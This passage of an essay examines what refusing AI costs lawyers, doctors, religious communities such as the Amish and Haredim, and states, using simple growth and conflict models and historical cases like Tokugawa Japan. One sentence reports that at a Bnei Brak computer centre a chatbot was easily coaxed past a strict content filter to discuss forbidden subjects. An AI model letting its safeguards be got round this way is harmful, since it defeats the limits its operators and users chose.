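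Jurors may expect radiologists to use AI before the guidelines require it. AJMC (2026) reports that jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with an AI system that correctly detected a bleed or a cancer. A radiologist who never runs the software leaves no record of disagreeing with it, but an injured patient's lawyer could have an expert run the scan through it later and show the jury the result.

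None of these examples is a court ruling against someone who refused AI. The legal pressure in late 2026 consists mainly of warnings, and it is most plausible for narrow tools that check human work and have a good record. A doctor with a milder objection could read each scan herself and run the software afterwards, but someone who refuses AI entirely could not.

### Liability for using AI badly

So far, lawyers have got into trouble more often by using AI than by refusing it. In April 2026, a federal judge in California sanctioned lawyer Lenden Webb because another lawyer at his firm had filed documents with AI-fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes him as the latest in a fast-growing string of lawyers fined over fabricated citations. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports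 that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

A lawyer who refuses AI avoids this risk in her own work, but Webb's case suggests that she could still be liable for colleagues she supervises who use it. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover competent use, verification of AI-assisted work, client consent and fees. These duties take time, which reduces the advantage of lawyers who use AI over those who don't.

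Doctors who use AI take a similar risk. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, told Physicians Practice that doctors currently bear the primary legal risk when AI contributes to harm, because they make the decision and sign the record. She advises them to get patients' informed consent and let patients decline AI. Her advice is about using AI safely, but it also gives a cautious doctor some reason to wait. An insurer could instead charge higher premiums to doctors who refuse a proven tool, which would make refusal costly before any court ruled on it.

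### Rights to a human or offline alternative

Laws can keep an alternative available after the market stops providing it. Since 2021, Sweden has required its largest banks to provide places to withdraw cash, so that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres from one. The Swedish rule doesn't make shops accept cash, but New York City has required most shops to do so since 2020.

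In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life. Because the principle is so broad, legislators and courts must decide which services have to remain available on paper or in person.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to avoid decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right doesn't apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene. But the rule doesn't guarantee a decision free of AI, because the human can read the software's recommendation before deciding.

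These rights mostly protect customers and citizens who refuse AI. Such a right is easier to justify for a patient, who takes most of the risk herself, than for a doctor, whose refusal may put patients at risk. English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, so a notice in the waiting room wouldn't protect a doctor whose refusal was negligent.

Customers' rights can help producers who refuse AI by giving them work. If courts had to offer a human interpreter on request, some interpreters could earn a living without competing against software. Somebody would have to keep paying for such services as fewer people used them. An office that costs €100,000 a year to staff costs €10 per visit at 10,000 visits a year and €200 at 500, so a government that wants to save money has a reason to shorten its hours. A rule with a measurable minimum, like Sweden's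 25-kilometre standard, makes such cuts harder.

A right to a human interpreter also requires trained interpreters. If students expect AI to take most other interpreting jobs, few will pay for their own training, and the courts may have to fund it.

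## Communities: income, births and members who leave

Unlike a firm or a profession, a community that refuses AI gains most of its new members through births. It can therefore fall behind its neighbours in income and still grow faster than they do.

### How a community can grow while it falls behind

Suppose couples in a community have n children on average, and a share r of those children remain members as adults. This share is the community's retention. If everyone marries another member and all the children survive, the community multiplies in each generation by

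(n × r) / 2 + c

where c is the number of converts per existing member. The division by two is there because a couple has to raise two adult members to replace itself.

If couples have six children and the community retains 85% of them, each generation is 2.55 times the size of the last. With two children per couple and the same retention, the ratio is 0.85 and the community shrinks. A community whose couples have six children holds steady if it keeps a third of them. The table assumes no converts and 27 years between generations.

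| Children per couple | Retention | Multiplier per generation | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 85% | 2.55 | 20 years |
| 6 | 50% | 1.50 | 46 years |
| 6 | 33% | 1.00 | holds steady |
| 4 | 85% | 1.70 | 35 years |
| 4 | 50% | 1.00 | holds steady |
| 2 | 85% | 0.85 | shrinks |

A community whose income per person grows slowly can still gain a larger share of its region's income if its population grows fast enough. Suppose a community starts with a tenth of a region's people and a tenth of its income. Its income per person grows by 1% a year and its population by 3%, while its neighbours' income per person grows by 2% and their population stays the same. After 50 years, the average member earns 39% less than the average neighbour, but the community has a third of the region's people and 23% of its income.

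If AI widened the lag in growth of income per person to four percentage points a year, the community would still have a third of the people after 50 years, but only 6% of the income. Its average member would earn 86% less than a neighbour outside it. Fewer than 85% of the children would probably stay in a community that poor, so the formula can't treat retention as fixed.

### Who leaves first

A member stays as long as her income in the community, plus the value of belonging, exceeds what she could earn outside, minus the hardship of leaving. Belonging may mean shared faith, or neighbours who help when she is ill. The hardship of leaving may include losing touch with her parents.

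Suppose belonging to a community and avoiding the cost of leaving are together worth €20,000 a year to each member. A carpenter and a bookkeeper each earn €30,000 inside the community. Outside, he could earn €32,000 and she could earn €45,000, so both stay. If AI then raises outside pay by 15%, his pay gap grows to €6,800 and hers to €21,750, so only she leaves. As the pay gap widens, the most employable members therefore leave first, and the community loses their earnings and whatever they could have taught.

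AI won't necessarily raise what every member could earn outside the community. If it takes over most bookkeeping, a member who keeps books would earn less outside and have less reason to leave, even if people who adopt AI are much richer on average.

Israel's kibbutzim are a good test of how pay affects whether members leave a community. They traditionally shared all income equally, so a productive member could earn far more elsewhere. They didn't refuse technology, and many ran modern farms and factories, so their history is evidence only about the effect of pay gaps.

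The economist Ran Abramitzky tracked people who joined or left kibbutzim between the 1983 and 1995 censuses. In *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, he found that those who left were more educated than those who stayed. Leavers with little education tended to have other skills, which were reflected in their later wages. People who joined had earned less beforehand than those who didn't, and this gap was larger among the more educated.

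When a high earner leaves, everyone else's share falls, which can lead others to leave. Suppose three members produce €70,000, €45,000 and €30,000 and split the total equally, getting about €48,300 each. If belonging and avoiding the cost of leaving are together worth €5,000 to each member, the first leaves. The other two then get €37,500 each, so the second leaves too. At €10,000, only the first leaves, and at €25,000 nobody does.

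Kibbutzim lasted for decades partly because leaving was expensive. In Stanford Magazine, Abramitzky points out that a member who left could take her skills with her but not her house. When a financial crisis in the late 1980s hit some kibbutzim harder than others, the ones that stayed wealthy lost fewer members and kept more of their equality. Ideology also helped kibbutzim last, but it was weaker among people born on a kibbutz than among the founders.

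From 1998, many kibbutzim began paying members based on their productivity, according to the Cato Institute. They gave up the equal pay that had set them apart, and the communities survived. A religious community that refuses AI could similarly let members use it at work. The pressure is probably still much weaker than on a kibbutz, since measured productivity gains from AI are a few per cent at most firms, while a kibbutz engineer gave up most of the pay her skill could have earned.

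### Rules that keep out the half-committed

Burdensome rules drive people away, but Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that strange and apparently wasteful prohibitions can also help a religious group succeed. Members of a congregation benefit from each other's participation, so people who take part half-heartedly make it worse for the rest. Leaders can't easily measure commitment, but they can impose a rule that only committed people will accept.

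Suppose a congregation has 60 committed members who each give it ten hours a week and 40 half-committed members who each give it two. Average participation is 6.8 hours a week. If a committed member values each hour of that average at €10, the congregation is worth €68 a week to her. It is worth €13.60 a week to a half-committed member who values each hour at €2.

The congregation now bans AI, which costs each member €25 a week in lost earnings and convenience. The half-committed members leave, and average participation rises to ten hours. A committed member now gets €100 minus €25, or €75, which is more than she got before the ban. The half-committed don't return, because even the livelier congregation is worth only €20 to them, less than the €25 they would lose by giving up AI.

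If AI becomes more useful and the ban costs €40 a week, the committed member is left with €60, less than she had when the half-committed members were still there. If the ban costs more than €100 a week, she leaves too. A ban on AI is a risky way to test commitment because its cost depends on what AI can do. A dress rule could keep out the same people without costing members more as AI improves.

The sorting also occurs in laboratory experiments. When experimenters let participants choose to join a group whose members earned a lower return on private investments, free-riders tended to decline, and those who joined put more into the shared fund.

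Iannaccone's argument explains who joins a group better than why children stay, but there is some evidence on children too. Hurst and McConnell, in *An Amish Paradox* (2010), reported that one of the stricter Amish groups in Holmes County, Ohio, kept well over 90% of its children, while a more permissive group kept about 60%. Strictness may not be the whole reason, because children in the stricter group may also have had fewer skills that an outside employer would pay for.

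### The Amish

There were about 5,000 Amish in 1920. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates 421,200 in North America in June 2026. Their population grew more than eightyfold while their neighbours bought cars, televisions and computers and became several times richer.

The profile attributes this growth to families that average five or more children and to retention of 85% or more. Hardly any outsiders join. The profile puts the doubling time at about 20 years, but growth of 32% since 2017 implies 22 years, and the latest year's growth of 2.5% implies 28. The one-year estimate may be unreliable, since the number of congregations grew by 5.5% over the same period.

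Not all of these children can become farmers. If each couple has six children and 85% of them stay, the number of farms has to grow 2.55 times in a generation for every family to have one. A community with 1,000 farms would need about 6,500 after two generations. Parents can leave their own farm to one child, but the others have to buy theirs, and at $20,000 an acre, a 60-acre farm costs $1.2 million.

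Some young families move to where land is cheaper. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and no existing settlement dissolved. Other families take jobs or open businesses in towns, and Peaceful Societies (2017) reports that this draws them into using computers and smartphones. The land shortage therefore increases the pressure to adopt technology, even on people who would have been content to farm with horses.

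A shop owner has more need for accounting software than a farmer with thirty cows. An Amish delicatessen owner told Michigan Public (2013) that he kept his accounts with pencil and paper but would love to have QuickBooks.

Amish firms sell to outsiders but don't always compete with one another. WOSU (2024) reports that in Holmes County, one workshop may make a table's metal base while others build the drawers and glue the panels, so a small shop can survive on one task. In northern Indiana, many Amish men work in factories that build recreational vehicles.

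Amish incomes are hard to compare with their neighbours' because the American census doesn't ask about religion. Amish families also need less cash than most, because they buy no cars, pay no university fees and usually rely on their church for help with large medical bills.

Each church decides which devices its members may use by considering how a device would affect the community. According to Peaceful Societies, the Amish refused cars because they would pull the community apart, but accepted compressed air to power workshop tools. Allen Hoover builds a computer for Amish and similar businesses as a compromise. It runs word processing, spreadsheets and design software, and he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells about 400 a year. Some communities banned the machine because it was too much like an ordinary computer.

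Flextur, an Amish-owned manufacturer in Ohio, has gone much further. *This Amish company embraced robots—then made an even bolder bet* (German, 2025) describes a tradesman who drives his horse and buggy to work among robots there. The company used to make horse-drawn farm equipment, but turned to robotic welding and contract work for other industries when that market no longer offered enough business. According to German, the change allowed it to keep its workforce.

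Some Amish now use AI. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a repost of the opening of a New York Magazine article, describes a family in Holmes County whose church bans smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes and filtered internet access. The father, a minister, used ChatGPT to write his wife a Valentine's note. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* adds that a 21-year-old relative called the chatbot from his flip phone to research an excavator for his employer.

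These users are a small minority. A local historian estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That makes fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. Most of the others probably lack access or have never considered AI, rather than having refused it.

Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* quotes Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication. He says he would have to close his business if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. That is good evidence that a firm like his needs email and a computer, but not that it needs a chatbot. His cousin says he leaves AI at work and spends his time at home riding a horse or feeding chickens.

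The Amish have persisted by refusing technology mostly at home and giving in selectively at work. Their growth therefore isn't evidence that a community could refuse every tool its trades come to depend on. They may not face that choice over AI for some time, because chatbots can do much less of the work in carpentry and roofing than in translation.

### Haredi Jews

Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews, also have large families and limit their contact with the surrounding culture. They include Hasidic dynasties, each led by a rebbe, and communities centred on yeshivas (religious academies). About 1.4 million live in Israel, roughly 14% of the population, and women have more than six children on average. Many Haredim carry "kosher" phones without a browser, and many boys' schools teach little mathematics or English.

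Israel's Haredim depend on the state far more than the Amish do. About four in five Haredi women have jobs, but only a little over half of the men do, because many men study full time. Public money for students, families and schools replaces part of the lost income. Haredi parties have often held the balance of power in coalition governments, which helps protect these payments.

Their growth also makes the payments harder to sustain. If the average Haredi person received 10,000 shekels a year more from the state than they paid in tax, each other Israeli would have to contribute about 1,600 shekels with Haredim at 14% of the population, and about 4,700 at 32%, the share that Israel's statistics bureau has projected for 2065. There will be more Haredi voters to defend the payments by then, but everyone else will have a stronger reason to oppose them. In June 2024, Israel's Supreme Court ruled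 that the state had no legal basis for exempting yeshiva students from military service, and it blocked yeshiva funding for students who should have enlisted.

Rabbis began banning chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. JTA reported a blanket ban by more than a dozen rabbis of the Skver Hasidim, and Sapir describes a proclamation that 25 prominent rabbis signed in June 2023. More bans followed in 2026, partly because AI had become available by telephone. According to Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction*, a rabbinical committee in Israel can block numbers on kosher phones, but American communities have no equivalent.

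In January 2026, the leaders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a day of fasting against AI. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that they worried about people losing the ability to handle disagreement, and about students skipping the effort that makes religious study holy. In May, the leader of one of the two branches of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group, said that people who use AI were "descending directly into hell", according to Tikvah (2026).

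The Gur Hasidim issued one of the strictest rules. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* reports that members may not converse with an AI system, even to earn a living. They may use some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture, under supervision. The ban also covers AI customer service, so a member could break it by phoning a bank that uses AI to answer calls. Israel National News also reports that the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim are more lenient towards adults, who may look up specific and necessary information, but forbid teenagers to use AI alone.

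It is unclear how many people obey the bans. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, notes that some Haredim mocked the Satmar ban and that one group's rulings don't bind the others. A strict group is therefore easier to leave, since a member who needs AI for work could join a more lenient one and remain Haredi. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI every week. The survey was informal and probably attracted people already interested in AI, so the true figure could be much lower.

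The rabbis' campaign against the internet is a discouraging precedent for their resistance to AI. In 2012, some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear speeches against the internet. Keene reports that the organisers originally wanted a total ban but settled for filters. Online retail has since become central to Haredi livelihoods, partly because women can do it from home, and leaders acknowledge that it will unavoidably involve AI.

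In *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, Spiriton (2026) found the same pressure in Israel. David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative community, said that people there accepted filtered AI because they needed it to make a living. Some of his friends had removed their strict internet filters altogether because the filters made AI less useful at work. Restricting AI in ways that make it harder to earn a living can thus weaken other rules that people would otherwise have kept.

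Accepting AI carries a different risk for these communities, because it makes leaving easier. Spiriton describes a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city, where getting a chatbot past the strict filter to discuss forbidden subjects took only a few minutes. Malki, a 21-year-old who had left a Hasidic community about a year earlier, said she couldn't imagine having left without AI. She had been too frightened to contact the organisations that help people leave, so she asked a chatbot about jobs and how to tell her parents.

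A Haredi community that refuses AI may therefore lose members to better-paid work, while one that accepts it may lose members who discover that the outside world is less terrible than they had heard. Malki's experience is one case, and nobody has measured AI's effect on retention. With six children per couple, the community would still grow by 80% in a generation if retention fell from 85% to 60%.

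AI could also keep people in their communities by making outside work scarcer. Israel National News' *Will AI block haredim from entering the high tech world?* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that Haredi employment is rising and asks whether the state is training people for jobs that will disappear. A young programmer who couldn't find such a job would lose income whether or not she refused AI, but she would also have less reason to leave her community.

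### A community without births

The Shakers, a Christian sect that came from England to America in 1774, were celibate, so n in the formula is zero. Each member had to bring in one convert per generation to keep the group the same size.

The Shakers grew for several decades by recruiting adults at religious revivals and bringing up orphans, and by the middle of the nineteenth century they had several thousand members. Then the revivals faded, other institutions took in orphans, and factories offered young people wages. Most of the children the Shakers raised left when they grew up. A celibate group of 4,000 that gains only 0.3 converts per member in each generation has 108 members after three generations and 32 after four. Only a handful of Shakers remain, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine.

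Backward technology doesn't explain the Shakers' decline. They liked machines, invented some of their own and later used cars and electricity. Cosgel and Murray, in *Productivity of a Commune* (1998), found that Shaker farms and workshops were generally as productive as their neighbours'. The Amish refused much more technology and grew, because they had children and most of those children stayed in the community.

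### Hanson's forecast

The economist Robin Hanson expects low birth rates to shrink the world's population and economy for several centuries, with innovation almost stopping, until subcultures with many children, like the Amish, take over. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that the winning subcultures will be both very fertile and very insular, because fertile groups that stay close to the dominant culture lose too many of their young. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* quotes him as saying that the Amish and Mennonites, a related group, are doubling every twenty years and could dominate in a few centuries.

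A commenter on Overcoming Bias replies that there are fewer than three million Amish and Haredim. Even if they keep doubling every 20 years, they will number only about 100 million in a century, or 1% to 1.5% of humanity. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a takeover soon, but Hanson is thinking of a longer period. At the same rate, they would reach eight billion after about 230 years. If retention fell to 50% and couples still had six children, it would take more than 500 years, and a lot could change in that time.

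Another commenter on Overcoming Bias doubts that the United States could hold 300 million Amish in small rural communities. The commenter argues that they would have to have fewer children or move to cities, where contact with mainstream culture would reduce their birth rate. The Haredim are a counterexample to the claim about cities, since they have large families in Jerusalem and Brooklyn. Jabberwocking's *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes high fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated, but most Haredi women in Israel have jobs, which casts some doubt on that explanation.

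These communities also depend on people who live differently. The Amish sell furniture to outsiders, buy land from them and use their hospitals. As pacifists, they also rely on others to defend the country. In 1972, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed them to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, at about age 14. These arrangements are easy while there are about 800 other Americans for every Amish person. If there were only one other American for every Amish person, the Amish would have to train their own surgeons and either raise an army or go undefended. The descendants of today's Amish could still become a majority, but by then they would probably have given up many of the rules that make them holdouts.

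AI may also weaken the forecast if it can do research. Hanson expects innovation to stop as the population falls, but adopters could then keep innovating and growing richer with very few children. A fertile community might end up with most of the votes but little of the wealth, and its votes might eventually stop counting.

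## States: security, wealth and influence

The Amish can refuse to fight because the United States defends them. A translation bureau that falls behind loses customers, but its competitors can't take its property by force. A state that refuses AI has no government above it to defend it. If its rivals adopt AI and become much stronger, they can seize its territory or force it to change its laws, and no court can reliably stop them.

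The lack of an authority above states also makes it harder for them to refuse AI together. If a country's translators agreed to work without AI, the government could punish anyone who broke the agreement. Two rival armies could make the same promise, but each would have to watch for cheating and respond to it alone. Agreements among AI developers in rival countries have the same weakness.

### Why falling behind is more dangerous for a state

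A modest economic gap can produce a large military one. Suppose two states start with equal output and spend the same fraction of it on their armies, but one refuses AI and grows more slowly. If its military strength is m and its rival's is r, its chance of winning a war in a simple model of conflict is m³/(m³ + r³). The exponent of three is an assumption about how decisive an advantage is. With an exponent of one, the chance would equal the state's share of their combined strength.

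| Growth gap | Holdout's share of output after 25 years | Holdout's chance of winning a war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 44% | 32% |
| 2 points | 38% | 18% |
| 5 points | 22% | 2% |

The rival may be able to get a better settlement without fighting. Suppose the two states disagree over something worth 100 to each, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. With even odds of winning, the holdout expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so it rejects any settlement worth less than 40. If its chance of winning drops to 18%, it expects only 8, and its rival can offer it a much worse deal.

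Geography can make up for some of this. If mountains or a sea double the value of the holdout's forces in defence, the holdout still has a 64% chance of winning after 25 years with a two-point gap.

States that refuse AI could fall further behind militarily than economically. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to have especially strong reasons to adopt AI early in weapons, economic planning and diplomacy, where moving first may bring an advantage.

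The pressure on states to adopt new technology also varies over time. Milner and Solstad studied two hundred years of technology adoption and found that countries adopt faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. They link the spread of technology to competition among states, so their finding implies that refusing a technology is safer for a state in some periods than in others.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

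By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. Japan was then divided into domains whose lords were constantly at war, and Morillo argues in *Guns and Government* (1995) that historians should treat these domains as independent states in a life-and-death competition. The Date family of Sendai sent 100 gunners to invade Korea in 1592 and 1,200 to the battle of Sekigahara in 1600.

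Morillo compares Japan with Europe and concludes that armies changed how they fought mainly because governments grew stronger, rather than because of the gun. Infantry could hold its ground only if the soldiers trusted one another not to run. Building that trust usually took drill, and only a ruler with enough money and authority could assemble and drill large numbers of men. On this view, a state couldn't become powerful just by buying guns.

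After Tokugawa Ieyasu won the battle of Sekigahara, his family's military government, the shogunate, ruled Japan until 1868. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin claimed that Japan then largely abandoned firearms and went back to the sword. In his account, warriors disliked a weapon that let a barely trained commoner kill a skilled swordsman, and the shogunate gradually restricted gun-making. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and saw Japan as proof that a society can give up an effective weapon.

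Later historians have found that guns were widespread in Tokugawa Japan. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 in circulation. Most were in the countryside, where farmers used them to scare deer and boar away from crops and hunters shot game. When officials inspected 1,040 guns in Matsumoto, they recorded 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence, and confiscated the other 500.

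The timing doesn't fit Perrin's account well either. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, long after the civil wars had ended. By around 1700, production had fallen to at most a few hundred a year.

Samurai kept their guns too. The historian Anne Walthall describes how they turned shooting into a respectable martial art, with its own schools and secret teachings. Eight schools produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621. Lords displayed guns in their processions, and in 1620 the shogun added a ritual salvo to the New Year ceremonies.

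Japan mainly gave up the competition to build better guns and larger armies. The Japanese knew from 1643 of flintlocks, which fire without a burning cord, but kept using matchlocks. Guns also played little part in domestic conflicts. Peasants seldom used theirs in protests, and lords generally didn't fire on protesters, so both sides could expect that a riot wouldn't escalate into a gun battle.

### What protected Japan, and what ended the protection

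Ieyasu defeated his last major enemies at Osaka in 1615, and after the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38 Japan had no serious civil war for two centuries. The shogunate made lords spend part of their time in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The journeys and second households used up money that the lords could have spent on soldiers. From 1607, the shogunate required official permission for gun orders at one of the main manufacturing centres. It later paid the gunsmiths there even when they had no orders, so that they wouldn't sell to anyone else.

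Unlike independent states, the lords therefore had a superior who could punish anyone who started an arms race. The shogunate had no superior, but it faced few foreign threats. It fought no foreign wars after the failed invasions of Korea in the 1590s. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and soon confined Dutch traders to a small island at Nagasaki. European states were too far away to send an army that could match the shogunate's.

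Peace probably explains more of the decline in gun-making in Tokugawa Japan than dislike of guns does. A lord with a storehouse of working matchlocks and nobody to fight had little reason to order more. The case is therefore weak evidence that a state can refuse a weapon it needs, but good evidence that military competition can stop for a long time when one government controls all the armies within reach.

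By the 1840s, that was no longer true. In 1842, Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, and the Japanese scholar Sakuma Shōzan judged Edo's coastal defences inadequate. In July 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned with a larger squadron in 1854, and the shogunate signed a treaty. Further treaties in 1858 limited Japan's control over its tariffs and put foreigners in Japan under their own consuls' courts.

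The shogunate couldn't afford to rearm the country alone, so it let the lords rearm, even though it would lose the control that had kept them weak. Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains that bought modern Western weapons, led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. The new government introduced conscription in 1873 and imported foreign industry and military methods as fast as it could.

Japan's restraint lasted as long as its rivals couldn't reach it with enough force. During that time, falling behind them did it little harm. A rival that grows half a percentage point faster every year increases its relative size by a factor of 2.7 over two centuries, but the slower state may hardly notice if the two never fight. Once steamships and better guns let rivals reach Japan in force, its loss became absolute as well as relative, and within five years it had less influence over its own laws than before.

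Distance would protect a state that refused AI today much less than it protected states in the past. Rivals could attack its banks and power stations over the internet without sending a ship. The state could disconnect some of these systems, though this would have drawbacks. Most countries also depend on foreign trade, which a stronger rival could use to put pressure on them.

### When effective institutions become mandatory

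In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the selection argument to the internal structure of states. "Anarchy" is the international relations term for the absence of any authority above states, even peaceful ones. They argue that states under competitive pressure have to adopt the institutions that make them powerful, and that new technology can change which institutions those are. Kulveit and colleagues quote their claim that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A technology that looks beneficial could thus make people worse off by strengthening unequal kinds of state.

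Early farming may have made life worse for most people in farming states while helping those states take land from their neighbours. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farming fed far more people per hectare, and grain was easy for rulers to store and tax.

European history gives the argument some support. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, asks why sovereign territorial states replaced other forms of organisation, such as leagues of trading towns. The territorial states standardised weights and measures, and their more orderly economies were associated with a greater capacity to wage war. But the replacement was slow. The Hanseatic League, a league of northern European trading towns, held its last general meeting in 1669, and the city-state of Venice stayed independent until 1797.

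States may change their institutions for reasons other than competition with each other. Some political scientists argue that rulers want as much revenue as they can get whether or not a rival threatens them, and that better transport and communications led to centralised government by making it cheaper to rule distant regions directly. AI could appeal to rulers in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if the government can control them, wouldn't take bribes or build a rival power base. If rulers adopt AI for these reasons, peace between states would remove only part of the pressure to adopt it.

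For the past two centuries or so, effective institutions have often been good for people too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states educated their citizens and gave them political rights partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. They contrast this with rentier states, which are funded by sources such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

AI could make more states resemble rentier states. Suppose a government raises 100 in tax, of which 80 comes from wages. If half the workers go on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue. Suppose AI later doubles the government's revenue to 200, but only 20 comes from wages. The same strike would then cost it 5%. If AI also does much of the work of the police and the army, fewer people could refuse an order.

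### Countries that forgo AI

A country might refuse AI to keep its government dependent on its people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries do this, people may end up with the least power in the countries with the strongest economies.

Suppose five countries each produce a fifth of the world's output. One refuses AI and grows five percentage points a year more slowly than the rest. After 25 years, its share has fallen to 6.7%. Its citizens may still control their government, but the other 93% of output comes from countries whose citizens may have lost much of their influence. Refusing AI would have protected the country's own people, provided its neighbours left it alone, but done little for anyone else.

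Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such limits are much less effective when few countries adopt them, and the more a limit costs, the more people gain by getting round it. A ban that kept a country five points behind its neighbours would be far harder to enforce than one that kept it a tenth of a point behind.

A country that lost influence by refusing AI could still have a lively culture. Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous peoples of North America to illustrate how a culture can flourish while losing relative influence. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, and digital media have spread cultural knowledge and strengthened connections between tribes. Yet these cultures remain marginal within the United States and Canada.

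The comparison describes a possible outcome better than it explains the cause. Many Indigenous peoples quickly adopted guns and horses. They became marginal because they lost most of their people and land through epidemics, war, forced removal and broken treaties, not because they refused technology. The cultural revival that Kulveit and colleagues describe also depends partly on modern technology, which a country that refused AI might be unwilling to use.

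Indigenous history also shows that a much weaker group can retain some legal power. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in eastern Oklahoma still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law because Congress had never abolished it. The Muscogee couldn't have imposed that claim by force, so they depended on the stronger state obeying its own courts, which it had often failed to do when it wanted their land.

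### Allies, law and influence without size

Many states survive even though they are far too weak to defend themselves against a great power. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. When rebels invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, the Organization of American States sent investigators, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. Costa Rica kept its independence and didn't rebuild its army.

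International law probably helps as well. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) finds that the violent takeover of whole states became rare after 1945, and attributes this largely to a norm against conquest. It also finds that states between two rivals were especially likely to disappear. Belgium was in that position in 1914, when Germany invaded it on the way to France despite a treaty guaranteeing its neutrality. Britain went to war over the invasion and Belgium recovered its independence, but only after four years of occupation.

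A norm against conquest wouldn't end the pressure on states that refuse AI, because stronger states can also use tariffs, loans and threats. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, an article in *International Security*, treats competition between great powers as endemic to the industrialised world. A small state may be safest under the protection of a great power. Its protector would then have some say over its policies, and might insist that it adopt AI if their armies had to fight together.

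A state's influence depends on voting rules and control of scarce technology as well as output. Malta produces about 0.1% of the European Union's output, but it can veto decisions on taxation because they require unanimity. Small states can also gain influence by holding the deciding votes, as Haredi parties have in Israeli coalitions. The Netherlands produces about 1% of the world's output, but its government can restrict exports of the most advanced chip-making machines because only a Dutch company, ASML, sells them. A state that refused AI would find it harder to remain the only supplier if foreign competitors could use AI to develop a substitute.

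### Refusing AI in some functions only

A state doesn't have to make the same choice about AI everywhere. It could use AI to defend its computer networks and still require human judges, teachers and welfare officers. Suppose full adoption would add two percentage points to yearly growth, and a tenth of that would come from using AI in these jobs. Refusing AI only in these jobs would then lower yearly growth by 0.2 points. Most governments could accept that, because even over 50 years it wouldn't greatly reduce their country's share of world output.

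Even military rivals can keep people in charge of some decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, since both had reason to fear a mistaken launch more than a slightly slower one.

Partial refusal is hardest in the army, where it might protect citizens most. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government that relies on them has to keep their loyalty. But a state with threatening neighbours would have strong reasons to automate its army. It could limit AI to defence against foreign attack and forbid it in domestic policing, though citizens would have to trust the government not to use the same systems against them in a crisis.

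### Governments that cited competition

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI safety. He then signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, directing federal agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and said the country was in a race with its adversaries.

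The European Commission also appealed to competitiveness in November 2025, when it proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It mostly cited the cost of regulation to European companies, while Trump's orders put more weight on national power.

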